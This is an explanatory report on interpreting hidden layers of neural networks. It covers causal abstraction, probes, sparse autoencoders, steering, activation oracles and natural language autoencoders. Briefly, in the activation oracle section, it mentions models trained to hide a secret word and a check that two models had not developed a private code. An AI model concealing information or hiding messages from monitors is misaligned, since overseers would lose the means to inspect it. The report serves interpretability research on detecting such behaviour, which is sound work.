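# Interpreting the hidden layers of neural networks from the meanings of their inputs and outputs

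## What in a network has a known meaning, and what it takes for a hidden state to have one

An artificial neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of simple calculations. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, adjusts these calculations until the network gives good answers on many examples. People know what the input numbers stand for (such as the words of a sentence or the brightness of pixels) and what the output numbers stand for (such as a label or the next word). The numbers in between, which make up the network's hidden layers, have no meanings given in advance. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find their meanings by working out the steps a trained network takes from input to output.

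In one approach, a researcher writes down a simple algorithm that could solve the network's task, guesses which part of a hidden layer corresponds to which quantity in the algorithm, and then changes that part to see whether the network's answers change as the algorithm predicts. The theory behind this approach is called causal abstraction.

### A network small enough to work out by hand

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers, x1 and x2. It has a single hidden layer of three neurons. A neuron is a unit that computes one number: it multiplies each number coming in by a fixed weight, adds up the results and, in this network, replaces a negative total with zero. With the weights filled in, the whole network is four lines long:

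- h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)
- h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)
- h3 = max(0, x1 + x2)
- output = (h1 + h2 + h3) / 2

For the inputs 5 and 3, the hidden neurons compute 2, 0 and 8, and the output is 5. These three hidden values are the layer's activation for those inputs. For the inputs 3 and 7, the activation is 0, 4 and 10, and the output is 7.

An intervention overwrites one of these numbers in the middle of a run. Suppose the inputs are still 5 and 3, but someone sets h1 to 6 instead of its computed value of 2. The output becomes (6 + 0 + 8) / 2 = 7. Only the values computed from h1 change. Such experiments are hard to do on a brain or an economy. In a neural network, as Geiger and colleagues point out, researchers can measure and set every number exactly.

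The input 5 means five because the network's builder decided it would. Training holds the output to a similar convention by counting any output other than 5 for this input as an error. No such convention fixes the meaning of the 2 in the hidden layer. Multiplying the weights into h1 by ten and dividing the weight out of it by ten changes the hidden number to 20 but leaves the output the same for every possible input. Swapping h1 and h2, along with their weights, also leaves the output unchanged. If the hidden 2 has a meaning, it has to come from how that number depends on the input and how it affects the output.

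A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab describes interpretability as something of a paradox. A network is a closed, deterministic system in which we can inspect every cause and trace all of the arithmetic. Yet doing so doesn't answer the questions people ask about a network, such as whether it treats all groups fairly.

### Causal models

Comparing a network with an algorithm requires a common format, such as a causal model. Geiger and colleagues define a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a rule that computes the variable's value from the values of the others. In one of their examples, X is a digit from 0 to 9, and Y is True when X is greater than 5.

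Setting a variable by hand means replacing its mechanism with a constant. If we set X to 8, Y becomes True, but if we set Y to True, X keeps whatever value it had, even 0, because the intervention cuts the link from X to Y and Y does not affect X. A table of which values occur together would show only that X is large when Y is True, and would miss this asymmetry.

A neural network fits the format of a causal model directly, with its neurons as variables and its weighted sums as mechanisms. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that any program or algorithm can take this form, so a piece of ordinary reasoning can too. The network is then the low-level model, and the hypothesised algorithm is the high-level one. An intervention on either has a definite result, so we can check whether the two results agree.

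### One task, two algorithms

Take four bits a, b, c and d, each either 0 or 1. The correct answer is True when "a equals b" and "c equals d" have the same truth value, so when both pairs match or neither does. This is the smallest version of a standard test case, the hierarchical equality task. Geiger and colleagues pose it with triangles, squares and pentagons in place of bits. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) each of the four objects is a list of four real numbers, and the task is the formula ((x1 == x2) == (x3 == x4)). Part of the appeal is that an algorithm for it suggests itself at once:

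- Y1 = (a equals b)
- Y2 = (c equals d)
- answer = (Y1 equals Y2)

Y1 and Y2 are the intermediate variables, which we would hope to find somewhere in a hidden layer. Because the algorithm is a causal model, it predicts the effects of interventions as well as the outputs for ordinary inputs. On the input 0, 0, 0, 1, Y1 is True and Y2 is False, so the answer is False. If we set Y1 to False by hand, the answer becomes True, even though a and b are still equal.

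Here is a rival, which pairs the bits differently:

- W1 = (a equals c)
- W2 = (b equals d)
- answer = (W1 equals W2)

| a, b, c, d | Y1 | Y2 | W1 | W2 | Answer (both algorithms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | True | True | True | True | True |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | True | True | False | False | True |
| 0, 1, 0, 1 | False | False | True | True | True |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | True | False | True | False | False |
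| 1, 0, 0, 0 | False | True | False | True | False |

The two algorithms agree on all sixteen inputs. Two bits are unequal exactly when they contain an odd number of 1s, so two comparisons give the same result exactly when the four bits contain an even number of 1s, however the bits are paired.

A network that answers perfectly could therefore be using either algorithm or another one, and more tests of its answers would not show which, because there are only sixteen possible inputs. Inputs with more possible values rule out some algorithms. With shapes, for example, the first algorithm answers False for triangle, triangle, square, pentagon, and the second answers True. But matching answers, over any range of inputs, do not show that the network and an algorithm reach them by the same steps. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi,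 2025) therefore distinguishes two standards. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatory faithfulness if its intermediate steps match the network's own.

The algorithms do imply different hidden states. Flipping both a and b changes W1 and W2 but leaves Y1 the same. So after the flip, a hidden state that stands for Y1 should still stand for the same value, but one that stands for W1 should not. Researchers can also look for the difference by intervening, usually with a swap, which copies an activation from one run of the network into another.

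### Dividing the coordinates, dividing the values

Saying that part of a layer "is" Y1 requires choosing which numbers in the layer represent Y1, and which settings of those numbers count as True and which as False. Geiger and colleagues call these two choices together an alignment. This sense of the word is unrelated to aligning AI systems with human values.

The network that computes the larger of two numbers shows both. A natural algorithm for this task has one intermediate variable, G, which is True when the first number, x1, is larger. The algorithm outputs x1 if G is True and x2 if G is False. To match this algorithm to the network, Geiger and colleagues divide the hidden neurons into groups called cells. The neurons h1 and h2 form the cell for G, and h3 goes into a leftover cell that corresponds to no variable. Cells may not overlap, and every variable needs at least one neuron. Projecting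 an activation onto a cell keeps only the values of that cell's neurons, so the activation (2, 0, 8) projects to (2, 0) on the cell for G.

That pair is still two numbers, while G is either True or False, so a value map assigns pairs to values of G. It sends (2, 0), (0.5, 0) and (40, 0) to True, and (0, 4) to False. Activations sent to the same value form a value class. The map can leave out some activations. For example, (2, 3) needs no meaning because no input makes h1 and h2 both positive. But each value of the variable must have at least one activation that maps to it.

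These two divisions do different things, though they are easy to confuse because both are partitions made in the same layer. Dividing the coordinates into cells determines where a variable is. (The coordinates need not be single neurons, since a researcher can first rotate the layer's axes and then divide the new ones.) Dividing a cell's values into classes is a claim about which differences between those values matter. Geiger and colleagues borrow a philosopher's example of a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. Saying that crimson made it peck would be misleading, because scarlet would have done the same, so the two shades belong in one class.

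Whether a class is a good one depends on how its members affect what happens downstream, and the paper's own example shows how this can go wrong. The pairs (2, 0) and (6, 0) both mean that G is True. Yet changing h1 from 2 to 6 on the input 5 and 3 changed the output from 5 to 7, whereas the algorithm with G set to True gives 5. The value map discards the size of h1, which still affects the output. The paper presents the algorithm as a proper abstraction of the network, but the arithmetic supports that only while h1 and h2 have the values that the current input gives them.

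### When a hidden state represents something

After picking a cell and a value map, a researcher still needs grounds for saying that the cell represents Y1 and does not just happen to vary with it. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) takes three conditions for representation that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept and makes each testable on a network.

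The condition she calls Information is that the activations carry information about the property. In the standard measure, mutual information, this is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property Z before one looks at the activation h, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The practical test is a probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict the property from the activation and then tries out on inputs that it has not seen. If the probe's error is low, the remaining uncertainty must be low too. The measure applies to the whole pattern of activations over many inputs. A single activation on its own, with nothing to compare it to, carries no information in this sense.

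However, it takes very little for something to carry information. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age even though no system there uses it. The same can happen in a network that solves the four-bit task. If we add a hidden neuron that is 1 when a equals b and 0 otherwise, and set its outgoing weights to zero, a probe will read Y1 off this neuron perfectly, but overwriting the neuron will never change an answer.

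The extra neuron doesn't meet the condition Harding calls Use, which requires the system to draw on the information to perform its task. To test for Use, a researcher removes the information about the property from the activation, leaves everything else as it was, and checks whether the output gets worse. Removing the information is hard because nobody knows in advance how the later layers decode it. Harding therefore proposes training many probes as stand-ins for those layers and requiring the intervention to make every probe's prediction less certain. Leaving everything else unchanged is also hard, because the same activation usually carries information about several properties. An intervention meant to erase whether a noun is singular might also scramble information about the sentence's grammatical structure, in which case a worse output wouldn't show that the system uses the noun's number.

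For the same reason, the output has to get worse in the expected way. Suppose a language model is predicting the verb after "the man with the children". If it gave "is" a probability of 99 percent before the intervention and splits evenly between "is" and "are" afterwards, that is evidence that it was using whether the subject was singular or plural. If it switches to "was" instead, the verb is still singular and something else has changed.

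Harding's remaining condition, Misrepresentation, is that the state can be wrong. She imagines that BERT, a language model from 2018, classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher attributes this to the model treating "waltzes" as a verb. For that explanation to be correct, some activation must carry information about parts of speech in general and, in this case, cause the later layers to treat a noun as a verb. The researcher can test this by changing the activation so that it represents a noun and checking whether the model then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical.

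This condition is the most disputed. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts similar versions of the other two but drops this one. Harding wants representation to explain why a system succeeds and misrepresentation to explain why it fails. The paper argues that neither explains anything on its own, so the possibility of error does not help diagnose whether a state represents at all. Harding calls the conditions building blocks for a theory of representation, does not offer them as necessary and sufficient, and expects the evidence for each to come in degrees.

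Both sides nearly agree on Information and Use. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, Information requires a representation to be an effect of features of the input, and Use requires it to be a cause of the network's behaviour. So one tests for Information by varying the input and observing the hidden state, and for Use by changing the hidden state and observing the output. The neuron with zero outgoing weights passes only the test for Information. A neuron that is 1 on every input can pass only the test for Use, since overwriting it may change many answers, but its constant value carries no information about a, b, c or d.

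## Reading a component from its inputs alone or from its outputs alone

Interpretability researchers often start without a hypothesis about the network's algorithm. They pick one component, such as a neuron, and look either at which inputs activate it or at how it affects the output. Each reading alone can miss a lot, as in the network that finds the larger of two numbers. Its hidden neuron h1 is active only when the first number is larger, h2 only when the second is, and h3 on every input. But all three affect the output in the same way. The output is (h1 + h2 + h3) / 2, so raising any of them by 2 raises the answer by 1. A researcher who looked only at outputs would label all three "makes the answer bigger", and one who looked only at inputs couldn't tell whether h1 affects the answer at all.

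### Labels from inputs

Reading a component from its inputs alone means collecting the inputs that activate it most, finding a label for what they have in common, and testing that label on new inputs. In *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) automated these steps for a network that sorts photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens, highways and skyscrapers. They ran 1,370 photographs through the network and recorded the activations of 64 neurons in a late layer. For each neuron, they used the photographs that produced at least 80 percent of its highest activation as positive examples and those that produced 20 percent or less as negative examples.

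The labels came from concept induction. Each photograph came with a list of the objects in it, and Dalal and colleagues linked those objects to a hierarchy of about two million concepts from Wikipedia. A reasoning program then searched the hierarchy for concepts that applied to the positive examples and not to the negative ones. It ranked the candidates by coverage, the share of all examples that a concept sorts correctly. For neuron 1, "crosswalk" ranked highest, with a coverage of 0.994.

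High coverage means little when negative examples far outnumber positive ones. With ten positives and a thousand negatives, a concept that applied to no photograph would score 0.99. The test with new images is therefore important. Dalal and colleagues searched Google Images for each label and fed the results to the network. Neuron 1 was active for 89 percent of the crosswalk images and 29 percent of the images for other labels. The neuron labelled "plank, casserole" had a coverage of 0.998, but only 4 percent of the new images for that label activated it.

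They accepted a label if at least 80 percent of its images activated the neuron, however many other images did too. Twenty labels passed. On a further set of images, 19 of the twenty neurons were significantly more active for their own label than for the others. But a label can pass without being specific. For example, 96 percent of the images of a central reservation, the strip between the two sides of a motorway, activated the neuron with that label, but so did 85 percent of the images for other labels. Some of the figures also conflict. For neuron 1, the paper reports that 91 percent of the further crosswalk images had activations above 8.72, but it gives their median activation as 4.13. The experiment also doesn't show whether the network uses a neuron to recognise a street, because nobody changed the neuron's activation.

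For language models, a second language model usually writes the label. It reads the passages on which a component was most active and describes what they share. The usual test is whether the label predicts where the component will be active in new text. Šekrst and Geld (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a label can pass this test by naming something that only tends to occur alongside what the component responds to. Such a label may fail when the data change.

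### Sparse autoencoders

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and a single concept may be spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore often label the features of a sparse autoencoder instead. This is a small second network that they train on a layer's activations. From an activation x it computes a much longer list of numbers a, most of them zero, and then rebuilds x from that list:

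- a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)
- x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

Here σ is a function that sets negative (and in some versions small) numbers to zero, and training adjusts the matrices W and the constants b. In the standard version, training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty that grows with the size of the entries in a, which pushes most of them to zero. Each entry of a multiplies one column of W_dec, which is a direction in the layer that researchers call a feature. An activation thus becomes a weighted sum of a few features. As Šekrst and Geld point out, nothing in this training requires a feature to mean anything to a person, so someone has to label the features afterwards.

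### Probes

To build a probe, the kind of classifier that Harding uses to test for Information, a researcher first chooses a concept, such as having a singular subject. In a simple probe, training finds weights w and a constant b such that w · h + b is positive when the activation h comes from an input that fits the concept and negative otherwise.

In the network that finds the larger number, a probe with weights of 1, −1 and 0 computes h1 − h2, which is positive exactly when the first number is larger. A probe with weights of 0, 0 and 1 and a constant of −10 is just as accurate at detecting whether the two numbers add up to more than 10. But no part of the network compares anything with 10. The researcher chose that threshold, and the probe's perfect score doesn't show whether the network uses it.

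### Labels from outputs

A language model ends by multiplying its last activation by a matrix W_U, which has one row for every token (a word or piece of a word) and gives each token a score. The higher the score, the likelier the token is to come next. Vocabulary projection applies the same matrix to a component's direction v:

scores = W_U · LayerNorm(v),

where LayerNorm is the rescaling that the model applies just before this step. When researchers apply the method to a whole activation, they call it the logit lens. The top tokens are those that the component would promote if its contribution went straight to the output. This takes a single matrix multiplication, but it skips every layer in between. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, found that it captures a component's effect less well in early layers.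 It also struggles with features that no word expresses, such as a position in the text.

The alternative is to amplify the component and see what changes. With a sparse autoencoder, a researcher can raise feature i's activation from a_i to a_i + s · a_max, where a_max is the largest feature activation at that point and s sets the strength. The decoder rebuilds the layer's activation from the changed feature activations, and the model continues from there. Researchers call this steering when they use it to push a model's text towards a concept, and it works only if the text stays fluent. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, amplified a feature for "hair" in Gemma-2, a family of open models from Google. At a low strength, this had no effect. At a medium strength, the model wrote about a girl with messy hair, and at a high strength it kept repeating the word "hair".

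### Where the two readings disagree

One feature in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' study is active mainly on sentences about business and competition, and amplifying it makes the model write about war. Both descriptions of the feature are correct, but they suggest what it does only when combined. It seems to promote "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

The study has one test for a feature's inputs and another for its outputs. In the input test, a language model reads a description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passes if the first five produce the higher average activation. In the output test, the researchers amplify the feature and two random others, and a judge model picks which of the three resulting sets of texts fits the description. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

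Across about 12,000 features and neurons in four models, descriptions based on top-activating inputs generally did better on the input test, while those based on outputs did better on the output test. The gaps reached 15 to 30 percentage points. Descriptions that used both kinds of evidence usually did best on both tests. Even the best descriptions passed the output test for only about two thirds of the features in the residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its result, and for half or fewer of those inside the MLP layers.

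The researchers also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The two were similar for 41 percent of features and had no clear relation for 13 percent. For 23 percent, the output-side description was a more general version of the input-side one, and for the remaining 23 percent the two combined into something new, as in the war example. The two descriptions probably disagree more often across all features, since this sample excluded every description that had failed a test.

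Input-side labels also depend on which inputs are tested. In some autoencoders, up to 29 percent of the features never activated on any text in the collection, so nobody could label them from inputs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built prompts from the tokens that these "dead" features promote or suppress. The prompts activated 62 percent of the sampled dead features from the residual stream and 9 percent of those from the MLP layers. Most of the successful prompts contained only a start-of-text marker and one token.

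### Input scores and output scores

Arad and colleagues give each feature an input score and an output score. Both scores use the feature's top twenty tokens under vocabulary projection. For the input score, they take up to 100 sentences in which the feature is strongly active and note the token in each where it is most active. The score is the share of these tokens that are also among the top twenty.

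For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and amplify the feature. Of the twenty tokens, they take the one that now ranks highest among the model's predictions. If its probability is p, its rank is r and the vocabulary has |V| tokens, then

- P = (1 − r / |V|) · p
- output score = P with amplification − P without it.

When the token ranks near the top, the bracket is close to 1 and the score is roughly the rise in probability.

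The researchers scored 100 features from each layer of two Gemma-2 models. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, they tended to have high output scores and input scores near zero. In the layers between, both scores were low. Most features had at least one score near zero, and only a few scored high on both.

Part of this split comes from how the scores are defined. A language model predicts the next token, so a feature that is active on "blonde" and promotes "hair" would have an input score of zero, even if its inputs are consistent. The exceptions fit this explanation. For example, one feature that scored high on both has "contact" as its top token, but amplifying it made the model write "lenses", which often follows "contact" and appears further down the feature's list of top tokens.

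Choosing features by output score makes steering work better. Arad and colleagues counted how often a feature's top tokens appeared in the steered text. When they kept only features with output scores above 0.9, the average count rose from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4, while discarding features at random made no significant difference. However, the count and the output score use the same twenty tokens, so they are bound to agree to some extent.

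AxBench is a more independent test, in which a language model grades the steered text on how well it expresses the concept, reads fluently and follows instructions. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average AxBench grade from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another. The two- to threefold improvement claimed in the paper is relative to the lower grades originally published with AxBench. Putting the request in the prompt still scored far higher, at about 1.07 for both layers.

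### Do readable features steer better?

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared whole autoencoders in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* They trained 90, covering three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability by having a language model describe a sample of each autoencoder's features and then predict which new passages would activate them. For steering, they used AxBench's grades, which run from 0 to 2.

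The two rankings agreed weakly, with a Kendall rank correlation of 0.298 (95 percent interval 0.16 to 0.42). This coefficient is the share of autoencoder pairs that the two measures order alike minus the share they order differently, so the more interpretable autoencoder of a pair was also better for steering about 65 percent of the time. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest autoencoders and slightly negative, though within noise, in the two densest groups.

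Wang and colleagues then selected features by their effect. They amplified each feature and measured how much the probabilities of the likeliest next tokens changed, whichever tokens those were. The features with the largest changes steered better than unselected ones, and better than those chosen by Arad and colleagues' output score:

| Model | All features | Selected by output score | Selected by size of change |
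|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 |

The paper reports an average improvement of 52.52 percent over the output score, but the averages in this table give about 30 percent.

The paper reports that the link with interpretability disappears after selection, with a correlation of −0.069. But this figure relates interpretability to the percentage gain from selection, not to the steering grade afterwards. An autoencoder that steered well from the start could gain little and still have the highest grade after selection. The study does establish that a good input-side label is a poor guide to whether a feature will be useful for steering.

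### Reasons vectors

Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, derive a neuron's meaning from labelled inputs and then test it by intervening. A neuron's reasons vector is the list of its activations on a sample of inputs. They treat each activation as evidence for the input on which it occurs: starting from equal probabilities, they multiply each input's probability by e raised to the neuron's activation, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. The strength with which the neuron counts for a proposition A, such as "the image shows a 3", is then

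D = ½ log (odds of A afterwards / odds of A before).

For the inputs (5, 3) and (3, 5), h1 is 2 and 0, respectively. The odds of "the first number is larger" go from 1 to e², so h1's strength for this proposition is 1. The strength is −1 for h2 and 0 for h3, which is 8 on both inputs. A neuron has a strength for every such proposition, so this measure suits neurons that respond to several things.

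In a classifier of handwritten digits, Hornischer and Leitgeb took the twenty neurons of a hidden layer that counted most against the digit in the image and pushed their activations the opposite way. For every digit except 1, the classifier then always gave a different answer. Changing the answer to one particular digit worked about 60 percent of the time for most digits. In a small language model, changing ten coordinates of the last layer reversed about 98 percent of its correct classifications of film reviews. But these are large changes, and it is easy to cause a wrong answer, so the significance of the first result depends on how often the same push to twenty random neurons would also change the answer.

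### Translating activations into text

A more recent approach trains a language model to describe activations in words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of several models to answer questions about those models' activations. Each question includes placeholder tokens. At an early layer, the researchers scale the activation to the length of each placeholder's vector and add it to that vector. They trained the copies on about a million examples with known answers, such as whether a review was positive or which words came just before the activation. A user can then ask about a new concept without training a probe for it.

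Nobody knows the full content of an activation, so one way to check an oracle is to plant known information in a model and see whether the oracle finds it. Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracle on twenty models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle identified the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method.

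Even a correct answer may not come from the model's knowledge, because an oracle might recover the input text from the activation and work out the answer itself. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tests this by training a model on biographies of invented people and then giving it only a name, so that the answer isn't in the input. According to Karvonen and colleagues, earlier translators barely beat chance on this test. Their oracles answered about 14 percent of the questions correctly for open models, up from 5 percent without the training, and 35 percent for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5.

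Oracles also tend to guess when they have no good answer. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) found that asking an oracle for a confidence number gave no useful signal, but agreement among twenty sampled answers did. A missing answer is also hard to interpret, because an activation may contain a concept that the oracle can't put into words (*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, 2026).

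A natural language autoencoder is trained mostly without known answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trained one language model, the verbaliser, to describe an activation h, and another, the reconstructor, to turn the description back into an activation ĥ. The training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖². For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the activations. Always guessing the average activation would capture 0 percent.

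Šekrst and Geld object that a good reconstruction shows only that the description identifies the activation. In the network that finds the larger number, "the inputs were 5 and 3" is enough to compute the activation (2, 0, 8) exactly, but it leaves out what any of the three numbers does. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), which also studies these autoencoders, states that its notion of faithfulness does not cover the model's downstream computation.

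A partly false description can also give a good reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions made false claims about the input text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. Broad themes were more reliable than details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description included a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made little difference, which suggests that the two models had not developed a private code.

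In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the false claims by changing the training reward. If the reconstructor has to output a single activation, two descriptions that fit different ranges of activations can earn the same reward. Their reconstructor models the whole range instead, and this limited the growth of false claims in three families of open models.

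Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested descriptions by editing them. In one experiment, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt (the standing instructions) contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number. The researchers edited the description of one activation so that it described even numbers as penalized, turned the old and new descriptions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector instead. Šekrst and Geld accept that this connects the activation to the choice, but they add that the edit would have the same effect whether the activation encoded a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or just a tendency towards one kind of output.

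### Which of Harding's conditions each reading can meet

Top-activating inputs and probes can establish Information if they are tested on new inputs, including some without the property. The central-reservation neuron would look convincing if nobody had tried other images. Reasons vectors and an oracle's correct answers about planted facts are the same kind of evidence unless someone also intervenes.

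Amplification establishes only part of Use, because it shows that a component can change the output but not what in the input normally determines the component's activation. Strong amplification may also produce activations that never occur in an ordinary run. Vocabulary projection alone is even weaker evidence, because it involves no intervention.

Researchers cannot establish Misrepresentation from a component's inputs alone or its outputs alone. To call a state wrong, they have to know from the inputs what it normally stands for and show that the output follows the state when the state conflicts with the input. The experiment with the reward formula comes closest, since the model acted more as if even numbers brought a penalty although its prompt rewarded them. But the researchers put that state there themselves, whereas Harding's example is a mistake that a model makes on its own.

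## Deriving the meaning of a hidden layer from inputs and outputs together

Causal abstraction gives each hidden activation a meaning by running the network's inputs through a hypothesised algorithm, then uses the network's outputs to test that meaning. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. A person might add x and y and then add z, so the hypothesised algorithm has an intermediate variable S1 = x + y.

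Suppose we suspect that a group of neurons called L1 stores S1, the sum of the first two digits. We run the network on 4, 5 and 6 and record the activation of L1. Then we run it on 1, 2 and 3, but overwrite L1 with the recorded activation. If L1 stores S1, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If L1 had no effect, the output would stay at 6, and if the output depended on L1 alone, it would be 15. If L1 passes on nothing about the third digit, z, the output should also be 12 when we record L1 on 4, 5 and 0 instead.

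During the overwritten run, L1 represents the sum of x and y as 9, when it is actually 3. An output of 12 would therefore be some evidence of Harding's Misrepresentation, although the researchers introduced the error themselves.

### How an activation gets its meaning

Geiger and colleagues later turned this procedure into general definitions in *Causal Abstraction*. An alignment, as described earlier, consists of a cell of neurons for each variable and a value map for each cell. Nobody has to write the value maps for the hidden cells by hand, because the algorithm supplies them:

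1. Fix what the inputs and outputs mean.
2. Choose a cell C of hidden neurons for each intermediate variable Y.
3. Run the network and the algorithm on the same input x.
4. Project the network's activation onto C and call the result h_C(x).
5. Declare that h_C(x) stands for Y(x), the value that Y has when the algorithm runs on x.

Repeating the last three steps for every input gives the value map, which the paper writes as π_Y. For an activation z of the cell,

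π_Y(z) = Y(x), where x is any input with h_C(x) = z.

The formal definition only requires a meaning for the inputs, and we could derive the output's meaning by the same steps. In their worked example, however, Geiger and colleagues also fix the output's meaning, taking the answer to be True if one output neuron has a higher activation than the other. This is safer, because if we derived the output's meaning from the algorithm, we would interpret "False" as True in a network that got every yes-or-no question wrong, and so count it as always right.

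So far, the value map relates the hidden layer only to the inputs. It resembles a probe, except that it is a lookup table and needs no training.

### A network for the four-bit task

This network solves the four-bit equality task, in which the answer is False when exactly one of the two pairs matches:

- h1 = max(0, a − b)
- h2 = max(0, b − a)
- h3 = max(0, c − d)
- h4 = max(0, d − c)
- s = h1 + h2 + h3 + h4
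- score = 1/2 − max(0, s) + 2 · max(0, s − 1)

A positive score means True. If a and b are equal, h1 and h2 are both 0, and if they differ, exactly one of them is 1. The same is true of c and d, so s counts the unequal pairs. The score is 1/2 when s is 0, −1/2 when s is 1 and 1/2 when s is 2. The network therefore classifies all sixteen inputs correctly.

Our hypothesised algorithm computes Y1 = (a equals b) and Y2 = (c equals d) and answers True if Y1 equals Y2. We choose {h1, h2} as the cell for Y1 and {h3, h4} as the cell for Y2, and then run the network and the algorithm side by side:

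| a, b | Activation of {h1, h2} | Y1 in the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (0, 0) | True |
| 1, 1 | (0, 0) | True |
| 1, 0 | (1, 0) | False |
| 0, 1 | (0, 1) | False |

The bits c and d affect neither column, so these four rows cover all sixteen inputs. The value map sends (0, 0) to True and both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to False.

Geiger and colleagues built a larger network by hand for the version of the task with triangles, squares and pentagons, which has 3⁴ = 81 inputs. The output formula printed in their paper leaves both output neurons at 0 when both pairs match, so the True neuron would not be the higher one. The constant 1/2 in the network above avoids this problem.

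### Where the value map breaks down

The value map is ill defined if two inputs give a cell the same activation but give the variable different values. Suppose we had chosen {h1} alone as the cell for Y1. When a and b are both 0, h1 is 0 and Y1 is True. When a is 0 and b is 1, h1 is also 0 but Y1 is False. The value map would have to assign both True and False to the activation 0. As Geiger and colleagues point out, the algorithm is then not an abstraction of the network under that alignment.

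The same check can also show whether this layer represents W1, a variable in the rival algorithm from the start of this report, which the network's answers could not show. W1 is True when a equals c. On the inputs 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1, 1, all four hidden neurons are 0, but W1 is True for the first input and False for the second. So no part of this layer can stand for W1, whichever neurons we choose and however we rotate the axes.

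The map is also undefined for activations that no input produces. The cell {h1, h2} never has the activation (1, 1), because a − b and b − a cannot both be positive. If we set both neurons to 1 by hand, s is 2 or 3, the score is 1/2 or 3/2, and the network answers True whatever c and d are. With either value of Y1, the answer would depend on whether c equals d, so (1, 1) acts like neither value. Strongly amplifying an activation can also push it to a value that no input produces.

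Because of the gap, an intervention on the network has a counterpart in the algorithm only if it sets a complete cell to an activation that some input produces. If we set only h1 to 0, h2 still depends on the input, so Y1 might be True or False, and the change doesn't correspond to setting Y1 to either value.

Even a well-defined map may be wrong about what the network does. The extra neuron from earlier has a well-defined value map because it registers whether a equals b, but it has no effect on the answer because its outgoing weights are zero. Geiger and colleagues describe the meanings of hidden cells as assigned "by stipulation". The algorithm is an abstraction of the network only if these stipulated meanings agree with cause and effect in the network, and checking this requires an intervention.

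### Swapping activations between inputs

The intervention is the swap, which the papers call an interchange intervention. It needs two inputs, a base and a source. Write N for the network's answer and A for the algorithm's. The two results to compare are

- N(base; C ← h_C(source)), the network's answer on the base while we hold the cell C at its activation on the source
- A(base; Y ← Y(source)), the algorithm's answer on the base while we hold Y at its value on the source.

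With 1, 1, 1, 0 as the base, the hidden activation is (0, 0, 1, 0), so s is 1 and the network outputs False. With 0, 1, 0, 0 as the source, the hidden activation is (0, 1, 0, 0), so the cell {h1, h2} has the activation (0, 1). Copying this into the base run gives (0, 1, 1, 0), so s becomes 2, the score is 1/2 and the network outputs True.

In the algorithm, Y1 is True and Y2 is False on the base input, and Y1 is False on the source input. Replacing the base's Y1 with the source's makes Y1 equal to Y2, so the algorithm answers True, which matches the network's answer after the corresponding intervention. Without the intervention, the network answers False on both inputs, so it cannot have produced True by repeating either answer.

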